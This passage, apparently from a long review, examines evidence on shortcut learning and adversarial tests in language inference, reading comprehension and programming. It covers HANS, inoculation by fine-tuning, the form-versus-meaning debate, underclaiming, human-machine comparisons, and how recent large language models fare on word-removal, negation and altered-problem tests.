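The agreement figures are also hard to interpret, because even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever that model was right. Mathew gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. The higher figure can't be correct for this comparison, because a model with 89.1% accuracy would then have to agree with the hypothesis-only model on at least 46.8% of items, which is more than the reported agreement. If 45.8% is correct, the debiased model agrees with it about as often as a perfect model would. But the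 hypothesis-only model would then be poor at detecting artifacts, since fastText had reached 67% on SNLI hypotheses.

On 150 test items selected for negation and word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six items. Mathew did not test the model on HANS and simulated the comparison of debiasing strengths. The study is therefore weak evidence that the method reduces reliance on artifacts, and it provides little information about product-of-experts training itself.

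### Learning from the few counterexamples

Pretraining may improve robustness without special debiasing. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, attribute the better results of pretrained models to their ability to generalise from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as poorly as models trained from scratch. MultiNLI contains only a few examples that contradict the overlap rule.

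This explanation is also consistent with He and colleagues' results. They applied the same debiasing method to ESIM, which can represent word order but, unlike BERT, is not a pretrained encoder. ESIM's F1 score for "not entailed" on lexical overlap rose only from 3.2 to 19.6, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 78.1% to 68.9%. Debiasing gives the counterexamples more weight, but the model still has to learn something general from them. BERT and ESIM also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

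Tu and colleagues found that training models on suitable additional tasks alongside the main one improved accuracy on difficult NLI and paraphrase items without lowering it on ordinary ones. Most of the gain again came from generalising better from counterexamples, the training examples where the correlation does not hold.

To test what happens as counterexamples disappear, He and colleagues put a label name in front of every SNLI hypothesis. In training, the name was the correct label for a chosen share of examples and a random label for the rest. In testing, it was always random. At a share of 90%, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while debiased models lost at most about five. At 100%, both kinds performed at chance, because the weak model predicted every training example perfectly and the debiased model therefore received no training signal. He and colleagues conclude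 that researchers in that situation need additional information, such as new or modified examples.

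## What does failing one of these tests prove about a model?

A model may fail one of these tests because it learned to rely on a cue in training, which is what researchers assume when they retrain it to stop. It may also fail because it can't represent the distinction the test depends on, in which case retraining won't help. Or the test may be flawed, because its labels are wrong or it requires something unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

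On HANS, Decomposable Attention failed because it ignores word order, while BERT failed mostly because it lacked relevant training examples. RoBERTa's apparent failure on CheckList's questions about Sean and Ethan was probably due to a labelling mistake. A low score looks the same in each case, so finding the cause takes a further experiment.

### Training on a few of the failures

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed such an experiment. They take a model trained on an ordinary dataset and score it on that dataset's test set and on a challenge set. They then continue training on a small number of challenge examples, until the score on the ordinary development set has not improved for five passes through the examples. Finally, they score the model on both test sets again. They distinguish three outcomes:

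| Challenge score | Ordinary score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the level of the ordinary score | Stays the same | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model has a fundamental weakness |
| Rises or stays the same | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because one contains artifacts that the other lacks |

They tried this with ESIM and Decomposable Attention on five of Naik and colleagues' stress tests, and with two reading comprehension systems, BiDAF and QANet, on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences:

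| Challenge data | Result of the extra training |
|---|---|
| Word overlap, negation | The gap closed. ESIM needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of it. |
| Spelling, length | Neither score changed much. |
| Numbers | The gap closed after 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for Decomposable Attention, but both did substantially worse on MultiNLI. |
| Distracting sentences | BiDAF closed over 60% of the gap after 400 examples, but its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. QANet behaved similarly. |

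One hundred examples are less than 0.03% of MultiNLI's training data, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the word-overlap and negation tests exposed a gap in the data that is easy to fill. But within each test, every item ends with the same added phrase. Naik and colleagues' retrained network had learned to ignore one such phrase and did badly when they used a different one. ESIM may also have learned to ignore a specific phrase, so its recovery doesn't show that it can handle overlap or negation in general.

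The result on numbers shows that a challenge set can have artifacts of its own. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, and Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules scored over 80% on this test. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The distracting sentences always come at the end of the paragraph, which is a similar flaw.

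"Fundamental weakness" is the least certain of the three interpretations. ESIM had lost only 2.5 points on the length test to begin with. On the spelling test, a version of ESIM that also took individual letters as input did no better, which suggests that unfamiliar word forms were not the whole problem. However, Belinkov and Bisk's translation system recovered most of its losses on several kinds of misspelling after training on text with the same kinds of errors, so a model that improves little with a few examples might improve more with a larger number.

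The method is also uninformative when nearly all the challenge items have the same label. Naik and colleagues' antonym items are all contradictions, so a model could get them all right by always answering "contradiction", but its MultiNLI score would fall sharply.

Stronger encoders can still show this trade-off. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to a large RoBERTa model that draws inferences from tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved the model's results on such examples but lowered its scores on the original tests. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses the concern that inoculated models overfit to the challenge set's artifacts.

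### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, see failures like BERT's on HANS as signs of a deeper limit. They define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people use expressions. Meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), and understanding an expression e means working out the intent i behind it. They use "language model" to mean a model trained only to predict text. Its training data contains many expressions but no intents, so they argue that it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

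They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often answered similar messages that way, and A reads meaning into the reply. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" to an object. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They do not think more text would solve the problem, since people keep finding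 new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

Bender and Koller cite the findings of McCoy and colleagues and of Niven and Kao as evidence that a model's apparent reasoning can be "a mirage". But they say their argument does not apply to systems trained on tasks such as NLI or reading comprehension, because the labels in those datasets contain information beyond form. BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI is such a system, so its failure on HANS doesn't confirm their argument, and a perfect score would not have refuted it.

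It is hard to say what result would refute Bender and Koller's claim. They predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they accept that it might score well on tests that do not expect perfection. They would also conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding if systems trained on separate texts in two languages, without any paired sentences, became as accurate as ordinary translation systems. To that extent, the dispute is about how to define understanding, which no test score can settle. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, traces it to a blog post and a 2018 discussion on Twitter, and notes that the claim has sometimes caused confusion.

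### The danger of claiming too little

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, finds the argument convincing under some definitions of meaning but objects to how others have used it. Jang and Lukasiewicz, for example, cited it to motivate a new training technique for language models, but the technique still used only form and so could not have helped if the argument is right.

Bowman calls this *underclaiming*, by which he means implying that the best systems are much less capable than they are. His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 attack on SQuAD systems. In 2020, Linzen cited it in support of a statement about "current deep learning systems", although Jia and Liang had tested only systems older than BERT. Later systems did much better. These are F1 scores:

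| System | SQuAD | ADDSENT | ADDONESENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (2017) | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT, smaller version (2018) | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet, smaller version (2019) | 89 | 69 | 77 |

XLNet's error on both attacks, measured in lost F1 points, was about half of ReasoNet's. It still scored 20 points lower on ADDSENT than on ordinary questions, so the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. Bowman knew of no results for the best systems of 2021, so he could show only that claims about them lacked evidence, not that they were false.

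Studies of BERT caused a similar problem. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader of this literature would compare the successes of new systems with the failures of old ones. On a small set of pronoun puzzles in SuperGLUE, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

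Bowman also objects to citing absolute scores on tests written to fool a model, because that model scores zero by design. Even a careful annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority on matters of judgment, and would score zero on a test made up of those disagreements. Yet Talmor and colleagues cited results on Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation.

Bowman thinks underclaiming makes warnings about real harms less credible. If a company finds that a system works well for its purposes, it has little reason to trust researchers who say the system doesn't understand language. It may then ignore the same researchers when they correctly warn that the system is biased. Underclaiming may also lead society to prepare too late for more capable systems. Those systems could make surveillance and misinformation more effective or, in the worst case, cause a catastrophe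 by pursuing badly specified goals.

He therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to make three things clear:

1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best current ones;
3. whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

He does not propose the same rule for successes. Developers try to fix a model's failures in the next version and preserve its successes, so reports of failure go out of date sooner.

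In an online discussion of the paper, one reader accepted the criticisms of particular papers but doubted Bowman's explanation that researchers were overreacting to hype. Authors in many fields, including ones without hype, make existing methods look bad so that their own look better. Bowman conceded that his framing was "a little bit too charitable" to some authors. Another reader pointed out that old evidence can still apply to new systems, and that authors who think it does could explain why. Bowman's rule allows this, since it requires authors to identify the model but doesn't forbid citing old results.

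### Competence and performance

Many of these tests compare models with people, which raises the separate question of whether the comparison is fair. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics and psychology the distinction between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when asked to show it. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

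Psychologists use this distinction when they study infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. The distinction can also help confirm a real difference between species. Chimpanzees might fail to speak English only because their vocal tract is wrong for it, so researchers taught one sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

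Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer. His examples come from image recognition:

- **Give machines human limitations.** Some image attacks use changes too faint for people to see. When researchers required an attack to fool networks that received images through a simulated retina, the altered images also fooled people who saw them briefly.
- **Give people machine limitations.** Networks label some patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, but they have to choose a label from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
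- **Adapt the task to each.** As researchers crop a picture, people's ability to recognise it drops suddenly at a certain size, while a network's declines gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. With crops chosen for networks, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

Some failures remain after such adjustments. Nine image networks could learn to judge whether two shapes touched, but they were at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one problem of this kind, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. The limited choice of answers can't explain this difference, because people and networks chose between the same two labels.

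The same precautions matter for language. Like an image network given noise, an NLI model with three labels can't reject a scrambled sentence unless researchers add an "invalid" label, as Gupta and colleagues did. Practice also matters, and BERT trained on far more GLUE examples than the people who set the human score did.

Human performance on these tests also needs checking. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", which means judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, for example, so models should not be judged against a perfect score on that test.

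Inoculation is one way to look for competence that doesn't appear in a model's performance, but the results don't always show whether the extra training revealed an ability or created it.

### Do constructed failures predict failures on ordinary text?

Even a fair test may use sentences that nobody would write. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, studied ordinary text instead. They repeated SQuAD's collection procedure almost exactly, with paragraphs from Wikipedia, as in SQuAD, and from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. They ran more than 100 systems from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions.

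To interpret a difference in scores, they split it into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L is a model's average error, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the populations of questions they were drawn from. The first part measures how far researchers have tuned their models to the old test by using it repeatedly. The second measures the effect of moving to a different kind of text, and the third measures random variation from drawing the new sample.

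On the new Wikipedia questions, the models' scores differed from their old ones by only 1.5 F1 points on average, so repeated use of the test had not made their scores misleading. The other sources were harder for the models:

| Source of the text | Average drop in F1, models | Average drop in F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

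The human scores come from members of the research team, who each practised on 500 questions with known answers and then answered about 1,000 from each set. That preparation makes them a better match for trained models than crowd workers without practice. They scored 95.1 on SQuAD and lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions and 3.0 on the Amazon questions, so the change of source hardly affected them. XLNet matched their SQuAD score but fell to 81.7 on the Amazon questions.

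Miller and colleagues could not explain the models' drops by differences in answer types, sentence structure or the reasoning required. On Reddit, for example, the change in answer types predicted a loss of only two to three points. Training on more datasets did not reliably help. One system trained on six datasets beat every SQuAD-only system on Reddit and Amazon, but many others trained the same way were little or no more robust.

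These results support the conclusion drawn from the constructed tests that a human-level score on SQuAD did not mean human-level reading. They do not show that a particular failure on a constructed test predicts a particular failure on ordinary text. Miller and colleagues also ran Jia and Liang's ADDSENT attack on the same systems, but compared the results only with the original SQuAD scores. Those scores predicted performance on ordinary text better than performance under the attack. A linear fit to them explained 89% to 99% of the variation between systems on the four new test sets, but only about 73% on ADDSENT.

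Systems with higher SQuAD scores tended to do better on both ADDSENT and the Amazon reviews, so those two scores would probably correlate even if the attack added no information beyond the SQuAD score. To show that it does add information, researchers would have to check whether, among systems with similar SQuAD scores, those that score higher with the added sentences also score higher on Amazon reviews.

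### What a claim about ability requires

How much evidence a failure must come with depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model cannot represent the distinction. | Its design rules the distinction out, or it still fails after training on many varied examples with several random seeds. |
| Its training data never required the distinction. | Extra examples fix the failure, even for wordings and constructions they did not include, and ordinary scores do not fall. |
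| People have an ability that the model lacks. | Both take the same correctly labelled test, with comparable instructions, practice and choice of answers. |
| The model will fail in use. | It fails on a representative sample of text from that use, or on a test that is known to predict such failures. |
| Current systems share the weakness. | Current systems fail the test too. |

Showing that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee an ability takes much less evidence. Researchers need only a set of correctly labelled items that clearly require the ability and that a high-scoring model consistently gets wrong.

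## Do large language models still fail these tests?

Most of the failures described so far came from encoders fine-tuned on a single dataset. A large language model (LLM) usually gets its task as an instruction in the prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples. It therefore has less opportunity to learn one dataset's cues, but its pretraining data may include the benchmark itself.

The near-total failures on HANS have disappeared in the larger models, and errors on Adversarial NLI have become less common. Models from 2025 and 2026 still answer many items on old benchmarks correctly after researchers have removed words that a reader would need, and they often give a familiar answer when a small edit has changed the task. Few of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

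### Word overlap

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, gave eight LLMs items from HANS, the challenge set for word-overlap shortcuts, with no examples in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, with McCoy and colleagues' original BERT result for comparison:

| Model | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
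| BERT, fine-tuned (2019) | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 41% | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 84% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini-Pro | 98% | 49% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 74% | 80% |

GPT-4 also accepted about 96% of the hypotheses that did follow, so it wasn't rejecting everything. GPT-3.5 scored about 58% on subsequence items whether or not the hypothesis followed, which looks more like guessing than following a rule.

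Examples in the prompt could make a model follow the old rule again. After seeing three random MultiNLI items with their labels, LLaMA2-Chat-70B labeled almost every hypothesis as entailed. It scored at least 99.6% where the rule gave the right answer and at most 3.6% where it gave the wrong one, much like BERT.

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS overall, between the average HANS scores of McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers and linguists. Newly trained BERT models still do badly. Min and colleagues' BERT scored 52% on HANS, and *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on a method for finding shortcuts, reports 52.4% overall and 9.5% on the misleading overlap items.

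A higher HANS score does not always mean better inference. When Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a graph of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom, its HANS score rose to 87% but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, so GPT-4o answered "not entailed" more often, which happens to help on HANS.

Word overlap still has some influence on newer models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B tended to do better on datasets in which premise and hypothesis shared more words, although those datasets may also be easier for other reasons. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors that Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 use to represent sentences. Even in the later layers, a sentence was often no closer to its paraphrase than to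 a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. This matters for search systems that compare texts by such vectors, though the comparison does not test the models' answers.

### Negation and cues learned in training

Yuan and colleagues also repeated a version of Naik and colleagues' negation test, which adds irrelevant phrases such as "and green is not red". GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

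Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, investigated what happens inside a model when it ignores a "not". They wrote 648 pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only by a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They checked which of two possible next words each model rated as more probable, so guessing would score 50%. Six open-weight models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, chose correctly for 92% to 97% of the sentences without a negation but only 45% to 58% of those with one.

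However, adding the negation made the right word more likely relative to the wrong one in at least 95% of the pairs, though often not by enough. Zhou and colleagues found that attention modules in the later layers, which carry information from earlier words to the current position, were promoting words associated with the negated concept. Disabling these modules from a suitable layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. The models therefore had a working mechanism for negation and a shortcut that overrode it. The test covers only sentence completion by fairly small models, so it is weak evidence about how a large chat model would answer a question.

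Zhou and colleagues traced the shortcut to pretraining, but fine-tuning can also teach an LLM new shortcuts, as it did with encoders. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose among five diagnoses for invented patients. Some training cases included an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time but added no clinical evidence. The trained model scored 65.8% on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. A training method that discouraged reliance on the suggestion raised the score on the misleading cases only to 45.2%.

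### Contrast sets

Recent evidence on contrast sets comes mainly from new sets rather than the ten that Gardner and colleagues built in 2020. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) presents pairs of short texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, that test whether a model can distinguish misogyny from text that mentions or condemns it. Simpler classifiers classified both texts correctly in at most 82% of pairs, while a strong LLM with a suitable prompt scored near the maximum. A set that one LLM has almost solved can still reveal errors in weaker systems, but it can't show how much better other LLMs are than that one.

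### Reading sentences without their nouns

Overstability has lasted longer than the failures on HANS. In 2021 and 2022, Talman and colleagues removed whole classes of words from benchmark items and found that fine-tuned encoders kept much of their accuracy, although people found many of the damaged items hard or impossible to label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment with eight LLMs, querying the commercially hosted ones in November 2026.

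To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated *retention*, the share of above-chance accuracy that a model keeps after an edit:

R = 100 × (accuracy after the edit − chance) / (accuracy before the edit − chance)

RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MultiNLI items and about 72.5% with the nouns removed. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept about 39.2 of its original 54.5 points above chance, a retention of 72%.

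Damaged input also made some LLMs give the same answer to almost every item. When nouns were removed from MultiNLI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87% of the items the same label. Partly because of this preference for one label, its retention calculated from raw accuracy was only 22%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore corrected for such preferences where they had scores for each possible answer. They subtracted each answer's average score over all items before picking the highest. With this correction, DeepSeek's retention was 49%.

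| Model | MultiNLI, intact | Retention without nouns, MultiNLI | Retention without nouns, Adversarial NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8% | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 23% |
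| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 38% |

The systems that answered directly retained 36% to 72% on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to defeat earlier models. The figures for Mistral and Grok are not corrected for answer preferences, so they may be too low. Size made little difference on MultiNLI, where the two OLMo models retained almost the same share. With the words shuffled, the four open-weight LLMs again retained much more on MultiNLI (32% to 52%) than on Adversarial NLI.

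Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, retained about as much on Adversarial NLI as on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that every other system retained at least twice as much on MultiNLI, but by their own figures Mistral retained only about 1.6 times as much. Grok is therefore a less clear exception than they suggest, and its sample was small.

### Had the models memorised the answers?

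A model might answer a damaged item correctly because it remembers the original from its training data. If so, it should retain more of its performance on items that occur in that data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could check this for OLMo because the text used to train an earlier version is public. They searched it for sequences of 13 word pieces from the benchmarks and found 72% of the premises in the first round of Adversarial NLI and 21% of those in MultiNLI. Yet the models retained less of their performance on Adversarial NLI. Across 80 comparisons within datasets, they also retained no more on items whose premise appeared in the text than on other items.

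In an earlier study, *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained two models from scratch and compared the models' scores on whole benchmarks with their scores on items that did not overlap with the training text. They also found virtually no difference that they could attribute to memorisation. Most of the overlaps came from premises, which the benchmark makers had taken from public sources, and seeing a premise doesn't reveal the label.

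The other explanation is that the damaged items still contain cues. MultiNLI's annotation artifacts include "not", "no" and "never", and these words remain when the nouns are removed. For example, without its nouns, the hypothesis "The tourists did not visit the museum" becomes "The did not visit the", which is nearly meaningless but still suggests a contradiction. Keeping only the nouns and verbs gives "tourists did visit museum", which no longer contains the cue.

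Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used this difference to distinguish memorization from the use of shortcuts. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Two other LLMs wrote hypotheses, some following MultiNLI's instructions and examples and others following instructions that ruled out the best-known cues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the results, and 368 items passed their checks: 168 in MultiNLI's style, 148 without the cues, and 52 sentence pairs from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

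If memory explained the high retention on MultiNLI, it should have disappeared on these new items. It did not:

| Edit | Retention, MultiNLI style | Retention, without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every LLM retained more of its performance on the MultiNLI-style items when the nouns were removed than when the function words were, so these items depended more on function words than on content. The pattern reversed on the cue-free items for all seven models that also took that test, because removing the function words destroyed the cues but left most of the content a model needs to compare the two sentences.

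This is strong evidence that shortcuts can explain the result without memorisation. It does not show that the models cannot draw inferences, since they scored 93% to 98% on the intact cue-free items. Those items were easy, but a model relying only on the known cues could not have scored so well.

High retention can also come from prior knowledge. On yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without any of the evidence they were supposed to read. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always choosing the most common answer, so word cues in the questions are an unlikely explanation, and the models probably already knew many of the facts.

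Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mention several limits. Most of the new items had a label from only one volunteer, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the cue-free hypotheses were longer. The training data of most of the models are unknown, so the models may have memorised MultiNLI itself. Among the new items, the hosted models did consistently better on those that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve, but this was not the case among the original MultiNLI items.

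Many of the model answers still marked wrong on MultiNLI may be defensible. Madaan and colleagues read 40 items on which Llama 3.1 405B disagreed with the official label and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the model's answer.

### Small edits to programming tasks

A useful assistant should ignore a typo but notice when "maximum" becomes "minimum". Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested this on 50 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They edited each exercise up to ten times in a row, asked six models for a Python program after each edit, and ran the programs on the tests for the original exercise. This gave 11,853 generations.

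The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with three reasoning models: o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program that passed the original tests solved the old exercise, whatever the edited prompt asked for. In half of the prompts, Ismailov and Asanova also replaced the descriptive name of the function that the model had to write with the neutral name "solved":

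| Edit | Should the program change? | Passed old tests, name kept | Passed old tests, name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a tenth of the words at each step | No | 85% | 65% |
| Replace a common noun with jargon | Unclear | 56% | 46% |
| Reverse a key word, such as "max" to "min" | Yes | 46% | 34% |

The models could evidently recognise a familiar exercise from its function name even when much of the description was missing. The paper puts the total loss at 90% of the prompt, but it also says each step deleted a tenth of the *remaining* words, and ten such steps would leave about 35%.

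After a key word was reversed, models still wrote a program that solved the original exercise 46% of the time. Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as having reacted to the edit, but this overstates how often the models solved the new task, because a program can also fail the old tests by being wrong. Between 8% and 15% of programs failed even before any edit. But keeping the old program may be reasonable if the function's name still contains "max", because the prompt then contradicts itself. The 34% rate with the name removed is therefore better evidence that models overlooked the change.

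The jargon results are harder to interpret. In one exercise, the program had to count stretches of "non-space characters", and the edits changed "characters" to "graphemes", "phonemes" and "morphemes". All the models still split the text at spaces. A human programmer might well do the same, since written text contains no phonemes to separate.

### The format and wording of the prompt

LLMs are also oversensitive in a way that fine-tuned encoders were not, because their answers can depend on how the prompt is laid out. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) tried 320 equally reasonable formats on 53 tasks. For each task, it measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats it found. The median difference was 17 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6 for GPT-3.5. The largest was 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56 for GPT-3.5. Pezeshkpour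 and Hruschka reported similar sensitivity to the order of options in multiple-choice questions.

These results predate the current models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) later paraphrased benchmark questions instead of changing their format. Among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, more accurate models also answered more consistently (a correlation of 0.79). Among smaller models the correlation was negative (−0.51), because some weak models consistently gave the same wrong answer. The result for the larger models suggests that sensitivity to wording decreases as models improve, but it does not directly address format or option order.

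### Altered mathematics problems

GSM8K is a popular set of school math word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The solution steps stayed the same, so a model that understood a problem should have been able to solve every version.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For 21 of the models, the score on the original problems was in the upper part of the range, which the researchers suggest could be a sign of memorised test items. GPT-4o scored only negligibly lower on the new versions than on the original problems.

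Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that seemed relevant but did not change the correct answer. For example, a problem might ask how many apples someone bought and mention that five of them were bruised, which could lead a model to subtract five. Adding such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They hypothesise that the models of the time were incapable of "genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitated steps from their training data.

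The variation between sets is weak evidence for that hypothesis. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem. Its score on a set of 100 will have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 16 points apart. We would therefore expect gaps of 12 or 15 points from a model that makes occasional mistakes. A perfectly reliable solver would show no variation, but people also make arithmetic mistakes.

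The results from the 21 models are also not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have slightly easier numbers, most models would score higher on them. Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this and kept the new numbers close to the original range, which makes the explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

The irrelevant clauses are a more serious challenge, since a model that understood the problem should ignore them. But school problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so a reader may assume that each one matters. Researchers would need to test people and models on the same problems before concluding that models lack an ability people have. The 65% figure is the largest drop rather than a typical one, and it describes models from 2024.

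### Unfamiliar rules and unbelievable conclusions

Counterfactual tasks, such as those Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues used in 2023, change the rules of a familiar task. For example, 15 + 16 is 31 in ordinary arithmetic but 32 in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. A model that only repeats a practised procedure will answer 31.

Logic puzzles with false premises similarly require a model to set aside what it knows. "All birds are made of metal; robins are birds; therefore robins are made of metal" is a valid argument with an absurd conclusion. In December 2025, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* reported how well 14 models judged the validity of such arguments. Six scored above 95%, and the best group included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-20B. Five scored below 70%, with Llama 3.2 1B at 51.9%. Llama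 3.2 3B's answers matched the believability of the conclusion better than the validity of the argument, by 14.5 points. The strongest models tested had therefore largely overcome the bias toward believable conclusions, though short arguments in a standard form are easier than a task with new rules.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

Asking a model to reason step by step helped on some of these tests. When Yuan and colleagues did this in 2024, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on misleading constituent items but fell from 74% to 61% on misleading subsequence items. Its accuracy on the negation test rose by only four points. The weaker LLaMA2-Chat-70B gained much more. Its accuracy on misleading overlap items rose from 4% to 66% when a prompt that already contained examples also asked for reasoning.

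In translation, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could choose between nearly identical translations when the right pronoun depended on the context. When prompted to reason, GPT-4o chose correctly 97% of the time.

Reasoning did not help with the edited programming exercises. Ismailov and Asanova ran the three reasoning models only on prompts with the neutral function name. These models solved the old exercise four percentage points more often than the others after jargon edits, with no significant difference after reversals. The comparison is rough because only Claude Sonnet 4 was tested both with and without reasoning. A stronger model also writes fewer broken programs, which raises its pass rate on the old tests even if it responds to just as many edits.

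Grok 4.7's results do not show that reasoning eliminates shortcuts either. Removing the nouns from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new MultiNLI-style items lowered its score by 23 points less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. The models that answered directly showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 to 28 points.

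## Which of these methods passed into the testing of large language models?

Citations, reused data and shared authors connect the robustness research to a broad benchmark for language models, to the practice of provoking chatbots into harmful replies, and to recent tests that reword a task and compare the answers. These links are better evidence of influence than similarity alone, because a new test can resemble an old one without having come from it.

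### Typos and contrast sets in HELM

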